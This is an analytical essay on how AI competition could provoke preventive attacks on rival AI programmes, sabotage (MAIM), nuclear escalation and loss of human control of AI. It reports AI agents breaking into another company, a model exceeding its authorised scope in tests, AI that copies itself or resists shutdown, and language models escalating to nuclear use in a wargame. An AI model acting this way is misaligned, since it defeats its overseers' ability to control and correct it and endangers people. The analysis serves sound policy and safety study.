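Developers may also pause for reasons other than safety. OpenAI would have looked negligent in court if it had changed nothing after its agents broke into another company. Anthropic announced its November delay eleven days after its shares began trading, in what UA.News calls the largest initial public offering in history, which raised $81.3 billion. The shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds also had to buy them at the close. A reputation for caution may also attract customers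 and staff, in which case competition itself can lead a developer to pause. Amodei tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and he says those companies then usually take more interest in such practices.

A company's motives for pausing help predict what it will do next. A company that pauses to protect its reputation may stop pausing when the public loses interest, and one that pauses to avoid lawsuits may neglect the risk of a disaster that would leave nobody alive to sue.

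With better records, researchers could find out whether companies test models for less time just after a rival's launch. For each model, an evaluator inside the company could record when training ended, when each safety test began and finished, what the tests found, and when the company released the model. Suppose testing lasts 40 days on average, with a standard deviation of 15 days, and a rival's launch shortens it by 10. Researchers would need about 35 releases that followed a rival's launch and 35 that didn't to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the rate developers released models in the autumn of 2026, researchers could collect that many within a few years if the companies agreed to share the dates.

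## Attacking a rival's AI programme

Every pause and waiting period in 2026 depended on a developer agreeing to it. A government that feared a foreign AI programme could not count on that, and might try to stop the programme with hackers, saboteurs or missiles.

An attack on a rival's AI programme would almost always be preventive, meaning aimed at the rival's future strength. A half-trained AI model threatens nobody yet, so a state that attacked one would be acting on a forecast of the threat it might become. A pre-emptive attack, by contrast, responds to an attack that seems imminent. The usual example is Israel's destruction of Egypt's air force in June 1967, when war looked days away. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 was preventive, because Iraq was still years from having a nuclear bomb. RAND (2006) recounts the extensive American debate about both kinds of attack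 after 11 September 2001.

Besides data centres, an attacker could target chip factories, power lines, the models themselves, and the researchers and investors behind them, according to a chapter by RAND political scientist Karl Mueller in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The methods he lists include long-range missiles, assassination, and sabotage too subtle for the victim to notice. States have used or considered nearly all of these methods against other countries' nuclear programmes.

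### When an attack looks worthwhile

The argument for a preventive attack has four premises:

1. A rival is close to a decisive strategic advantage.
2. The threatened state can see this in time.
3. An attack would stop the rival or set it back a long way.
4. The attack would cost less than falling behind.

If all four hold, the state expects to gain by attacking. As an inequality, it attacks if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C* + *q* × *W*.

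Here *p* is the leaders' estimate of the chance that the rival will gain a decisive advantage if nobody interferes, *r* is the fraction by which an attack would reduce that chance, and *L* is the loss from living under the rival's dominance. On the right, *C* is the loss that an attack is certain to cause, for example through reduced trade and limited retaliation, *q* is the chance that the attack leads to a major war, and *W* is the loss from that war.

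The numbers below are invented, and subjection to a rival and a major war each count as a loss of 100. In one column, leaders expect AI to give a sudden and lasting advantage, and they have a cyberattack ready that might be mistaken for an accident. In the other, they expect AI to spread slowly, and only missiles would work against the rival's programme.

| | Sudden advantage, cyberattack | Slow change, missile strike |
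|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rival gains a decisive advantage (*p*) | 60% | 10% |
| Share of that danger an attack removes (*r*) | 50% | 30% |
| Expected loss avoided | 30 | 3 |
| Certain cost (*C*) | 2 | 5 |
| Chance of a major war (*q*) | 5% | 20% |
| Expected cost of attacking | 7 | 25 |

The cyberattack is worthwhile by a wide margin, and would remain so unless the risk of war exceeded 28%. The missile strike is worthwhile only if leaders are at least 83% sure that the rival is about to dominate them.

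Even the favourable case compares attacking only with doing nothing. After the cyberattack, the state still faces a 30% chance of subjection, and its total expected loss is 37. If negotiations could cut the chance of subjection from 60% to 35% without any risk of war, negotiating would be the better choice. A government that has never tried to negotiate can't know how far negotiations might reduce that chance.

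Because *p* is a belief, a government may attack over a danger that does not exist. Mueller thinks that leaders' expectations about AGI matter more for stability than the real rate of progress. He lists four powers that enthusiasts attribute to AGI: irresistible weapons, a reliable defence against nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and propaganda that could reprogram another country's politics. A president who believed in even one of these might put *p* far higher than a president who thought of AI as office software.

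### When states are likely to attack

The fullest study of these incentives is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025). It examines three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both findings.

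In the newsletter *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) quotes passages that give the four variables behind this judgement. Three correspond roughly to terms in the inequality: the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of an attack, and the attacker's expected losses. The fourth is whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable. This matters because only the *extra* risk of war that an attack creates counts against it. If leaders in the missile example thought a major war was 20% likely anyway, and that striking would not make it likelier, their expected loss from the strike would fall from 25 to 5, which is still slightly more than the 3 they would gain. American or Chinese leaders who think war with the other country is inevitable would therefore see less to lose in a preventive attack.

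The inequality also suggests why a state with a monopoly on AGI might be more dangerous than one that is behind. The monopolist may have better cyberweapons than its target, which raises *r*, and may expect to survive retaliation, which lowers *C*. A state that is behind would be attacking a stronger opponent that is about to become even stronger. An article in Lawfare describes how a monopolist might be tempted to launch a war of conquest before anyone else had AGI. But the article also raises the question of what would happen if the countries without AGI could still destroy the planet with nuclear weapons.

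James Fearon, writing in the same collection as Mueller, argues that a state with properly deployed nuclear forces is extremely hard to invade, with or without AGI, and can respond to threats to its vital interests by raising the risk of nuclear war. If he is right, *L* is much smaller for China and the United States than for countries without nuclear weapons, because neither could easily be conquered. But this would restrain their leaders only if they agreed with him.

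Two Cold War cases give some support to the low estimate. American officials considered striking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964, and in 1969 Soviet officials asked American officials how Washington would react to a Soviet strike on those sites. Neither country attacked, although both had overwhelming nuclear superiority over China. An American or Chinese leader considering an attack today would face an opponent with at least hundreds of nuclear warheads.

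China might have its own reasons not to attack. Mueller points out that Beijing could be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then steal the results and put them to use faster. It would then not want to destroy the research it planned to copy. Beijing might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considers the same choice from the American side in its report *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). The report recommends that the United States hold a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first, and putting AGI on the agenda of talks with Beijing. Press coverage focused instead on the possibility of bombing Chinese data centres.

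Stokes divides the competition into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. The pressure to attack would presumably be greatest in the middle two. He warns that the phases may blur together if AGI does not arrive at a distinct moment that outsiders can observe. He also argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, since a state would still have to turn it into wealth and weapons at a reasonable cost. A government that accepted this would have more time to respond without force, even after a rival announced that it had AGI.

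### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), under which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance. Hendrycks directs the research group Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

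Their threat works as a ladder. A state starts low and climbs only if the lower rungs fail.

| Rung | Example | What the target would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Agents learn how far a project has got and where it is vulnerable | Nothing |
| Covert sabotage | An insider tampers with training data, or hackers degrade a training run | A disappointing model, with no obvious cause |
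| Open cyberattack | Hackers disable a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant | An attack, but perhaps not who ordered it |
| Physical strike | Missiles or explosives destroy a data centre | An attack, and usually its origin |
| Wider hostilities | Threats against targets unrelated to AI | A general crisis |

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage by quieter means. They see mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) as both a policy and a description of the major powers' current position. In their view, a government has little reason to try to build superintelligence alone, because it has to expect its rivals to wreck the project. Those rivals have reason to act even if they don't fear conquest, because the project could lose control of its AI and endanger them too. To keep the arrangement stable,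 they recommend that states make the escalation ladder clear in advance, put large data centres far from cities, and develop inspections that could reassure rivals.

The threat of sabotage is a weaker deterrent than the threat of nuclear retaliation, because a country that starts a nuclear war may be annihilated, while one whose AI project is sabotaged loses the project and can start another. Suppose a state values a successful bid for dominance at 100, a sabotaged bid at a loss of 10, and not bidding at 0. It will then bid unless sabotage has at least a 91% chance of success. If sabotage were likely to grow into a war that the bidder valued at a loss of 100, a 50% chance would be enough to deter it, but peace would then depend on the fear of war.

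Giving a state a better alternative to racing is a safer way to deter it. If an agreement to share the benefits of AI were worth 40 to the same state, a 55% chance of successful sabotage would deter it from racing, even if it still lost only 10 when its project was sabotaged. MAIM therefore probably needs an agreement to go with it.

### Objections to mutual sabotage

MAIM's critics often raise the same few objections. The critics include Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*; Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank; and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

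Outsiders can't easily tell how far an AI project has got. Satellite photographs can show a data centre but not what the people using it have worked out. If a rival were close to superintelligence in one year out of ten, and intelligence agencies raised the alarm in 80% of those years and 20% of the others, about 69% of their alarms would be false. A state that attacked at every alarm would mostly hit projects that posed no immediate threat, and would still miss one dangerous project in five.

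Hendrycks and his co-authors expect espionage to do better than that, and Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an IAPS analysis of the separate claims in the MAIM argument, partly supports them. It treats China as competent at espionage and doubts that American projects will be secure enough to keep their technical progress secret. But it also notes that influential people in China appear more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, Beijing could have excellent information about an American project and still fail to see the danger in time to deter it.

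Sarah Kreps, who also wrote for the RAND collection, thinks the long period of ambiguity before AGI is the most dangerous part of the race. She suggests that faster and more transparent development could be safer, because rivals would share an understanding of where they stood. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, instead sees speed as the problem, because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. Kreps's proposal works only if the race becomes both faster and more open, but competitors who hurry usually have more to hide.

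Critics also complain that the red line is vague, since AI progress is gradual, unlike a missile launch. Hendrycks and colleagues are particularly worried about AI that rapidly improves itself by doing AI research on its own. Claude has quickly taken on more of Anthropic's research, for example, but there is no obvious point in that process for a foreign government to intervene. Abecassis argues for drawing the line well before runaway self-improvement begins, because once it has begun there may be no time to act. An earlier line gives more warning, but it also forbids work that looks harmless, so states would be less willing to accept it or to risk war over it.

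A vague red line can still deter. NATO never specified exactly which Soviet advance would lead it to use nuclear weapons, but Soviet planners had to allow for the possibility. Everyone could tell, however, whether Soviet tanks had crossed into West Germany. An AI developer can approach a vague line by accident, without making any decision that a rival could threaten to punish.

Sabotage might also fail, or succeed only for a while. Stuxnet, a computer worm, wrecked roughly a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant around 2010, but Iran went on enriching uranium. An AI model is harder to destroy than a centrifuge because its owner can keep copies in several places. Destroying computers is more effective against a model that is still in training. If an attack destroyed 70% of a project's computing power, a training run that would have taken four months would take about thirteen.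 The delay would be shorter if the government commandeered chips from other companies.

A developer that expected such an attack could spread its computers across many sites or put them underground. MAIM's supporters can answer that bunkers take years to build and that rivals would see the construction. But once rivals believe that a project will soon be out of reach, they have a reason to attack it sooner.

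Several RAND analysts still recommend this kind of protection. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive attacks and disruptions, modelled on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Burdette and Demelash suggest dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres. In the cyberattack example, if such measures meant that an attack would remove only 10% of the danger instead of 50%, attacking would spare the attacker an expected loss of 6 but bring an expected loss of 7, so the attacker would leave the data centres alone.

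This advice conflicts with MAIM, which relies on AI projects staying vulnerable. If America's data centres were impossible to sabotage, other countries would have little reason to attack them, but they also couldn't stop an American bid for dominance. China might then turn to other targets or race harder. Resilience is safer if it comes with inspections or other evidence that the protected project isn't a bid for dominance. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr similarly proposes that great powers rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience, without threatening to attack each other to enforce controls on AI.

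Mueller divides these measures into three groups. A state can make an attack unlikely to succeed, threaten to retaliate, or make leaving its AI alone more attractive, for example by sharing technology. Threatening retaliation is the least reliable of the three against covert sabotage, because a saboteur who expects to stay hidden won't fear punishment.

### What the reported Iranian strikes show

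Press reports in 2026 described Iranian missile strikes on data centres. If the reports are right, they are evidence that physical attacks on computing are a realistic threat. A large data centre can't move, and it depends on cooling equipment and power lines that are difficult to shield, so a country with ordinary missiles can put one out of action.

The strikes are very weak evidence of what the United States and China would do to each other. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so whoever ordered the strikes did not have to weigh the risk of a nuclear exchange between the two sides. They would be evidence of preventive attack only if Iran had been trying to hold back a rival's AI research. A country at war might attack a data centre, as it might a power station, to hurt the enemy's economy or to show that it can.

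### Taiwan

China could attack American AI without striking American territory by blockading or invading Taiwan, which could cut off the supply of AI chips. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that companies in Taiwan do most of the world's fabrication and packaging of these chips, and that moving such supply chains to the United States would take years. China would suffer too, but American export controls already deny it many of the best chips, so it has less to lose than it would under free trade.

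Closing Taiwan's chip factories would slow a rival's AI programme only gradually, because the chips already in data centres would keep running. If a country's AI computing power normally grows 2.5-fold a year, a month without new chips would leave it with 93% of the computing power it would otherwise have had, and a year would leave it with 40%. The closure could therefore hold back a project that was years from superintelligence, but would hardly affect one that was months away. If Beijing wanted to hold back a rival this way, it would have to act early, when it had the least evidence that the danger was real.

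American efforts to make chips at home have mixed effects on the risk of a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Once they succeed, an attack will do less harm to American AI, so China will have one less reason to launch it. Until then, Chinese leaders who fear American superintelligence can see their chance to slow it by attacking Taiwan disappearing. They may also suspect that the United States will be less willing to defend Taiwan once it no longer needs the island's factories.

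A war over Taiwan could lead governments to destroy each other's data centres, even if they would never start a war over AI. Mueller observes that either side might attack the other's AI sector to put pressure on its government or to weaken its economy and armed forces.

### How a limited strike could become nuclear

An attacker would probably intend to stop at a few data centres, but the conflict could escalate because each side's next move looks reasonable on its own. The escalation might run as follows.

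If an important American training run failed, engineers might not be able to tell whether a bug or sabotage was the cause. Fearon describes this uncertainty as a general feature of cyberwarfare and thinks it might mildly favour peace, because commanders who don't trust their own systems hesitate to start a conflict. It could also lead them to blame an enemy for an ordinary fault. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a confrontation unaware that hackers had already compromised its forces, and so overestimate its chances of winning.

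The United States then retaliates by cutting the power to a Chinese data centre. The blackout spreads to a city and to nearby military bases. China answers with a missile attack on a data centre in the United States, and American commanders propose bombing several in China. To reach targets deep inside the country, their aircraft and missiles would have to get past radars and command posts, some of which may also serve China's nuclear forces. Chinese officers would see their early-warning system failing and could not be sure whether the incoming missiles carried conventional or nuclear warheads.

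The attack on the first data centre was preventive, but leaders in both capitals now wonder whether the other side is about to use nuclear weapons, and that fear can lead to pre-emption. Brundage warns of an "imperative to strike first" in a state that thinks its rival is close to neutralising its deterrent. AI's effect on missile submarines and other retaliatory forces would add to this fear, whether or not a disarming attack was possible. A state that was losing the conventional exchange might also use a single nuclear weapon to force the other side to stop. Fearon lists such piecemeal use among the ways a nuclear power can resist coercion.

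Sabotage could lead to retaliation, retaliation to missile strikes, missile strikes to raids deep inland, and raids to nuclear use. If each of these four steps had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the sabotage would carry about a 6% risk of nuclear war. That is close to the 5% risk of a major war in the cyberattack example, where attacking was worthwhile. Leaders who thought each step only 30% likely would put the risk below 1%. Small differences in how likely leaders think each step is can therefore lead them to very different conclusions, and nobody has data for estimating these probabilities.

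### Whether an attack would buy time

A successful attack would delay one project. Whether it would make an AI catastrophe less likely would depend on how both governments used the delay.

The Osirak raid is a discouraging precedent. It destroyed the reactor, but Saddam Hussein responded by putting far more people and money into a secret effort to build a bomb. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the Iraqi programme had lacked direction before the raid. Iraq still had no bomb in 1991, when it lost the Gulf War and inspectors began to dismantle what it had built. The raid may have delayed an Iraqi bomb, but it also made Iraq more determined to build one, and a war and years of inspections did much to end the programme.

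A government whose AI programme had been bombed would have similar reasons to persist. It could move the work to military sites, exclude independent evaluators, and skip tests to make up the lost months. Suppose the original project had a 20% chance of losing control of a superintelligence, and a secret, hurried successor would have a 35% chance. The attack would reduce the overall danger only if it had at least a 43% chance of ending the programme for good. If that chance were 20%, the attack would raise the danger from 20% to 28%.

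The effect of an attack depends as much on the attacker's own programme as on the rival's. A government that set its rival back by a year could spend some of that year on safety. But it would also expect retaliation, and might want to finish its own superintelligence first. If both sides destroyed each other's data centres, they could slow AI development for years, provided that no third country took the lead and the war stayed limited. This is the best outcome an advocate of sabotage can reasonably hope for, and an agreement to stop development could achieve the same delay without a war.

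An attack makes the most sense if a project is clearly about to lose control of its AI, because the result may be a catastrophe for everyone, including the country that owns the project. That country's government might even be grateful for the attack. But evidence clear enough to justify bombing a data centre might also persuade its owners to switch it off. Contacting them by hotline would be quicker than a missile strike and much less likely to start a nuclear war.

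## How a nuclear crisis could weaken human control of AI

A strike on a data centre is only one way AI could bring nuclear powers to the brink of war. Whether such a crisis could trigger an AI catastrophe depends on two separate claims: that competition over AI makes a nuclear crisis more likely, and that a nuclear crisis makes people more likely to lose control of AI.

The two effects multiply. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AI competition raises the chance of a severe nuclear crisis in the next decade from 10% to 20%, and such a crisis raises the chance of losing control of a superintelligence from 10% to 15%. By this route, competition adds only half a percentage point to the chance of losing control. If a crisis instead raised the chance of losing control to 50%, competition would add four points.

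### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

Nuclear deterrence depends on *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. A state that has it can wait in a crisis rather than strike first, because it can still retaliate if attacked. States mostly protect this capability by hiding their weapons. Submarines carry missiles underwater, and trucks move them along forest roads and through tunnels, so an attacker doesn't know where to aim.

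AI searching satellite images and underwater sound might find weapons that human analysts miss. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast with the former American officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, discusses future AI that could make the oceans "transparent" and expose submarines. Better missile defence could stop any missiles that survived a first strike. Hackers could also use AI to attack the command system, which might prevent the order to fire from reaching intact missiles.

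Finding launchers and shooting down missiles work much better together than separately. Suppose a state has 60 mobile launchers with one missile each, and an attacker's chance of destroying each launcher doesn't depend on what happens to the others.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of shooting down each surviving missile | Missiles expected to arrive | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
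| 90% | 0 | 6 | 0.2% |
| 90% | 50% | 3 | 5% |
| 99% | 0 | 0.6 | 55% |
| 99% | 50% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.06 | 94% |

An attacker who can destroy nine launchers out of ten is still almost certain to suffer retaliation. Even in the last row, there is about a one-in-17 chance that at least one nuclear missile gets through.

According to Rendall and colleagues, James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. He might be right, in part because the table's assumption of independence may fail. If a cheap decoy fools the search software once, it may fool it everywhere, and ten missiles could survive together. The defender needs to save only a few weapons, so the attacker has to find nearly all of them.

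Timing is a weak point in Fearon's reply. Tunnels take years to dig, and an AI that improved greatly within months might find the launchers before their owner had responded. The reply is also less reassuring for command systems, because a single undiscovered flaw in them could disable many weapons at once.

Fear of a first strike is dangerous even if Fearon is right, because it could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Suppose a government counts striking first as a loss of 60 and being struck first as a loss of only 65, because its hidden weapons would survive. It would gain by striking first only if it were more than about 92% sure that an attack was coming. Now suppose its leaders come to believe that enemy AI has located all their missiles, and they raise the loss from being struck first to 100. They would then strike if they were just over 60% sure, even if no AI had actually found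 any of their submarines. The enemy, seeing that its rival has become more likely to attack, would also have more reason to strike first.

### How AI could mislead people in command

AI could worsen a nuclear crisis through the information it gives leaders, even if it offers no way to disarm anyone. Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in October 2026, Slovic and Lin argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could cause one by amplifying human blind spots and overwhelming decision-makers with information.

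The blind spot they stress most is *psychic numbing*, the failure of people's feelings to keep pace with the number of victims. They describe a survey experiment that asked nearly 3,000 American adults whether they would prefer to continue a winnable ground war with Iran or to end it sooner with a nuclear strike on a major city, which would prevent further deaths among American troops. When the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% of respondents preferred it, compared with 27.6% when it would kill 2 million.

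The respondents later saw both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but support for using a nuclear weapon at all rose to 40%, because the smaller strike, which would kill 100,000 people, looked moderate by comparison. The respondents had explicit casualty figures, so Slovic and Lin conclude that more accurate AI would not be enough to protect leaders from bad judgement.

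The experiment tested members of the public, not presidents, and didn't involve AI, so it is good evidence that the choice of options can distort a nuclear decision but only indirect evidence that AI would increase the distortion. Still, an AI system that drafted a list of options for a president could make a nuclear strike more attractive by adding a worse option.

AI can also lead to more serious errors by increasing the number of reports, even if each report is more reliable. Suppose an intelligence office writes ten reports a week, and one in fifty contains a serious error. With AI, it writes a hundred a week, and one in a hundred contains a serious error. A serious error now appears every week on average instead of every five weeks, and reviewers have a tenth as much time to check each report.

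### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military. An analyst had used AI to write the report, which claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN broke the story on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), published in The Intercept ten days later, is a commentary on CNN's reporting and doesn't independently confirm it.

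Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes CNN's findings in more detail. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format for official reports, a format military decision-makers are used to trusting.

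Four sources told CNN that the military moved towards intercepting the ship, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it and aircraft were already in the air, and one source said the report "almost started a war". Shortly before the planned operation, officials examined the report more closely, found the mistake and called the operation off.

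The US government has not confirmed this account. The Pentagon and the regional command that supplied the manifest information did not respond to CNN. A Defense Department official later told the Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational plans, and that it is committed to rigorous verification. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product.

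AI reached a wrong conclusion and made it look like ordinary intelligence. People asked the question, circulated the answer, planned the operation and called it off. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, said in Keating (2026), *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of the evidence behind it. Keating calls the episode a textbook case of *automation bias*, people's tendency to trust automated systems too much and overlook problems those systems haven't flagged.

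Biddle writes that the incident could have led to human extinction, a claim that goes well beyond the evidence. None of these accounts mentions nuclear forces going on alert, and there are many steps between boarding a ship and a nuclear exchange. But the incident suggests that AI can help create a confrontation between nuclear powers.

The incident is also some evidence that competition contributes to the danger. The Pentagon's January plan to spread AI quickly through the armed forces aimed for "American Military AI Dominance", and Ynet cites fear of falling behind China as one reason for the hurry. Officials told CNN that the government had no single standard for checking what AI tools produce. But nobody has shown that this analyst would have been more careful under a slower programme. The incident is not evidence that crises lead to loss of control, because the chatbot was carrying out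 the analyst's request, although it did so badly.

### From a nuclear crisis to loss of control

Rendall and colleagues count war and loss of control as separate dangers of an AI race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also list preventive war and takeover by misaligned AI separately, and argue that their assumptions differ enough that doubting one gives little reason to doubt the other. To connect them, one has to explain how a nuclear crisis would weaken people's hold on AI. No past nuclear crisis involved an AI capable of escaping control, so nobody has seen the whole process. Some parts have better support than others:

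| Step | Evidence that a nuclear crisis would cause it | Evidence that it would weaken control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders have less time to decide | Documented for nuclear alarms | Conjecture |
| They delegate more to machines | Analogous to the Soviet "dead hand" | Conjecture |
| They skip safety tests | Analogous to American missiles in 1962 | Partly documented: tests have caught dangerous AI behaviour |
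| Rivals stop talking | Analogous to recent disputes between the US and China | Conjecture |
| The institutions that oversee AI suffer damage | Conjecture | Conjecture |

American and Russian forces stand ready to launch as soon as they detect incoming missiles, so their leaders have only minutes to decide whether an alarm is real. Digi24's *Apocalipsa deepfake și „halucinațiile” inteligenței artificiale*, a summary of a Foreign Affairs analysis, adds that American law doesn't require the president to consult anyone before ordering a launch. The political scientist Nathan Orlando thinks hypersonic weapons and ways of evading radar could cut the decision time to three minutes, according to RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*.

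A president with three minutes to make a decision about missiles would have to rely on a summary, perhaps one written by AI. But that rushed decision wouldn't by itself weaken human control of AI. The hurry would have to spread to other decisions, such as whether to give a new model access to military networks. Leaders would usually have days to make those. The most dangerous part of the Cuban missile crisis lasted thirteen days, which is enough time to discuss a safety test, but many tests take longer than that to finish.

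The Cuban missile crisis is also the closest precedent for dropping safeguards in an emergency. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan describes how Air Force crews and contractors in Montana rushed the first Minuteman missiles onto alert in October 1962. The launch system was unfinished, and they improvised around safeguards against an unauthorised launch, though no missile was fired by mistake.

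A government in a similar position might demand the best available AI for cyberdefence before its developer had finished testing it. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it exceeded its authorised scope in tests, but in a nuclear crisis officials might have judged that fault the lesser danger. The Air Force could add the missing safeguards to its missiles later, but a government might find it harder to withdraw an AI that had copied itself to other computers or that its armed forces depended on.

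A nuclear crisis could stop the United States and China from working together to contain an escaped AI. China cancelled several military dialogues with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In February 2023 its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Neither dispute was a nuclear crisis, but both suggest that the new hotline for AI incidents could go unanswered in one. If an AI escaped during a standoff and began breaking into computers in both countries, each government might blame the other and retaliate.

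A crisis can also lead rival states to improve their communication afterwards. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 because messages had travelled so slowly during the Cuban missile crisis.

**Damaged institutions.** Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe an "accumulative" risk, in which successive disruptions from AI weaken society's ability to respond until its systems collapse. A nuclear war could do similar damage much faster. It might kill or scatter the regulators and engineers who know how to monitor advanced AI, and surviving governments would be busy trying to feed people.

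A large nuclear war would destroy power stations, chip factories and data centres. This could delay superintelligence by decades and make an AI catastrophe less likely for a time, though the war would itself be a catastrophe. The danger to human control of AI is greater in a crisis that stops short of war, or in a limited war that leaves the data centres running under emergency rules.

Fear could also make governments more careful. AI developers paused some of their work in 2026 after their systems caused harm, and a false alarm might lead armed forces to remove AI from their warning systems. The overall effect of a crisis on control of AI is therefore uncertain, and could depend on whether a government blamed AI for the crisis or hoped AI would rescue it.

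### The Soviet dead hand

The strongest precedent for delegating to machines is Perimeter, the Soviet system known in the West as the "dead hand". By the early 1980s, Soviet leaders feared that American missiles might kill them before they could order retaliation. Perimeter, which entered service in 1985, was meant to guarantee that the order would still go out.

According to former Soviet officers and designers, the leadership would switch the system on in a crisis. Sensors would then monitor Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions, and the system would check whether it could still reach the military command. If there had been explosions and the command did not respond, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire special rockets that would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

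The Soviet Perimeter system is good evidence that a state afraid of losing its second-strike capability may hand over authority it would otherwise keep. Rendall and colleagues call it a precedent for automating launch decisions, and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind. ChinaTalk's guests discuss why Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States doesn't. If AI threatened submarines and mobile launchers, more states might feel as exposed as the Soviet Union did. According to RTVI, Orlando reports that shrinking decision times have already led some experts to call for an AI-based dead hand, which he opposes.

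The Soviet Perimeter system, nicknamed "Dead Hand", is a weaker precedent for handing control to machines than its nickname suggests. By most accounts, Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and rejected it, so officers in a bunker kept the final decision. The planners also designed the system over years rather than handing over authority in a panic. Perimeter may have made a hasty launch less likely, because a leader who was confident that retaliation would follow his death had less reason to fire at the first ambiguous warning.

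Perimeter also had no goals and could not learn, so it couldn't escape control the way a superintelligence might. But a dead hand has to keep working after its owners are dead, while an enemy tries to disable it, and that requirement would be dangerous in an advanced AI. Such an AI would have to resist being shut down and reject orders that might be forged, and it could mistake a genuine order from its owners for an enemy trick. OpenAI suspected that training to resist malicious instructions had caused a milder version of this problem in the agent that wrote email-copying scripts. A military AI might fail in the same way, but this is conjecture.

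### Simulated crises between language models

If leaders handed decisions to AI in a crisis, much would depend on how the AI behaved. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested this with a game in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

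Each turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do, then chose their actual move without seeing the other's choice. They had 30 options, from surrender to full-scale nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a leader's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that leader knew it was an accident.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | Reached full strategic nuclear war |
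|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached full-scale war twice, both times by accident, although it had already chosen an extreme action each time. Gemini deliberately chose full-scale war once. Both sides made nuclear threats or other nuclear signals in 95% of games, but this is not the rate of nuclear use. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

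GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. If this pattern holds more generally, a model that seemed restrained in ordinary tests might become aggressive in a crisis, just when leaders were most tempted to rely on it.

There are good reasons not to treat these percentages as forecasts, however. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of other details in those scenarios. A deadline also meant that defeat would soon be final, but it didn't give the model less time to think. Each model appeared only 14 times, counting both sides of the games against itself, so the gap between 86% and 64% is a difference of three appearances. The models were also well behind the newest ones by the end of 2026.

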